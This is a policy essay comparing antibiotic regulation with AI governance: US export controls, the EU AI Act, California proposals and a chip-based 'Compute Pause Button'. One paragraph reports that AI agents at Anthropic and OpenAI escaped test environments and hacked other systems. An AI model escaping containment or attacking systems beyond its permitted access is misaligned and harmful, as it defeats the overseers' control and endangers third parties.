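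Investors, meanwhile, have more money at stake. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November, a record. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a public purpose against profit and have some freedom to hold a model back. But shareholders who bought shares for growth have no reason to welcome the delay.

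Developers sometimes hold back without being paid to. OpenAI limited who could use Astra's hacking abilities, and both companies are keeping their cryptography findings private. These steps cost far less than withholding a whole model, and they protect the companies from blame and attack. Danish farmers also gave up growth promoters without compensation, but the law applied to all of them and the cost was small. So the sixth prediction applies mainly where restraint is expensive and voluntary.

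Ho and colleagues raise the possibility of giving countries access to advanced AI if they accept common rules. Poorer countries might find this attractive, just as they might accept limits on antibiotics in return for better access to them. The offer would do less to persuade countries that already build frontier models.

### Legal force in America and Europe

American antibiotic policy suggests that a voluntary request works better when the agency making it also has the power to compel compliance. The United States is now trying something similar with AI. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of its next model,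 GPT-5.6, at the government's request. An analysis in the legal publication Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

Legal force changed what the companies did within days, but it is less clear what rule they have to follow next time. The FDA published the label changes it wanted and then reported antibiotic sales every year, so critics could see that preventive use continued. By contrast, the administration was refusing to release information on its framework as of early November, according to The Information.

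Under the EU's published rules, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

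Europe's bans on antibiotics as growth promoters still allowed prescribed use, and the AI Act may have a similar gap. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers the testing in which the agents escaped. If they are right, a developer could legally do its most dangerous work as long as that work stayed internal. If an investigation changed how companies contain their models, that would be good evidence that the law also reaches internal work.

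American legislators have more demanding proposals. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California announced plans in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. An updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set national minimum rules and add a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself.

### A binding pause through control of computing power

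Some researchers want to go further and make the most dangerous training physically difficult. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system that would block training runs above a set amount of computation. One of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns for such a pause.

Developers train frontier models on very large numbers of specialised chips, and the proposal would control these chips from manufacture to use. Governments would limit how many advanced chips companies could make and where they could sell them. A global register would record who held the chips, and sellers would have to check their customers' identities. Some chips would contain a tamper-proof limit on computation or need a licence that expired unless regulators renewed it. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that several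 of these tools, especially the hardware changes, are not ready for use.

The proposal mentions 10²⁵ operations as a possible first limit for a training run, and 10²⁰ operations per second as a figure for regulating clusters of chips. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach the training limit in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Annual inspections would come far too late, so the proposal relies on chips that enforce the limit themselves.

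Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that "governance without enforcement is ignored", that enforcement without checks encourages people to cheat in secret, and that inspectors need clear rules to know what counts as a breach. They also object that most AI rules cover how people use a finished model, although the danger may begin when the model is trained.

The antibiotic record partly supports them, since the Dutch benchmarks for farms achieved more than the UN's promise of a "meaningful" reduction. Chips are also a convenient point of control because far fewer companies make them than use them, as with the 26 drug companies in the United States. The objection that penalties cannot supply missing staff and laboratories matters less for AI than for antibiotics, because the few countries that train frontier models have capable governments. The larger obstacle is that those governments may not be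 willing, and Al Ramiah and colleagues say they do not assume that they are.

A fixed limit would also go out of date. Ho and colleagues cite estimates from before 2023 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need 10²⁴ in two years and 10²³ in four, so the limit would have to fall just as quickly to keep blocking that model. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the limit regularly, and note that the European Commission can already update the AI Act's computing thresholds without a full vote of Parliament.

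Treaties rarely take effect that quickly. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, as Cihon and colleagues point out. If the computation needed fell tenfold every two years, it would fall by a factor of about 300,000 over those eleven years. Smaller groups can negotiate faster. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a 26 percent cut in tariffs in eight months, while 125 parties later needed 91 months to agree on 38 percent. A pause negotiated only among the countries that make advanced chips and train frontier models would have a better chance of being agreed in time, but it would have to include both the United States and China, which are now using chip rules against each other.
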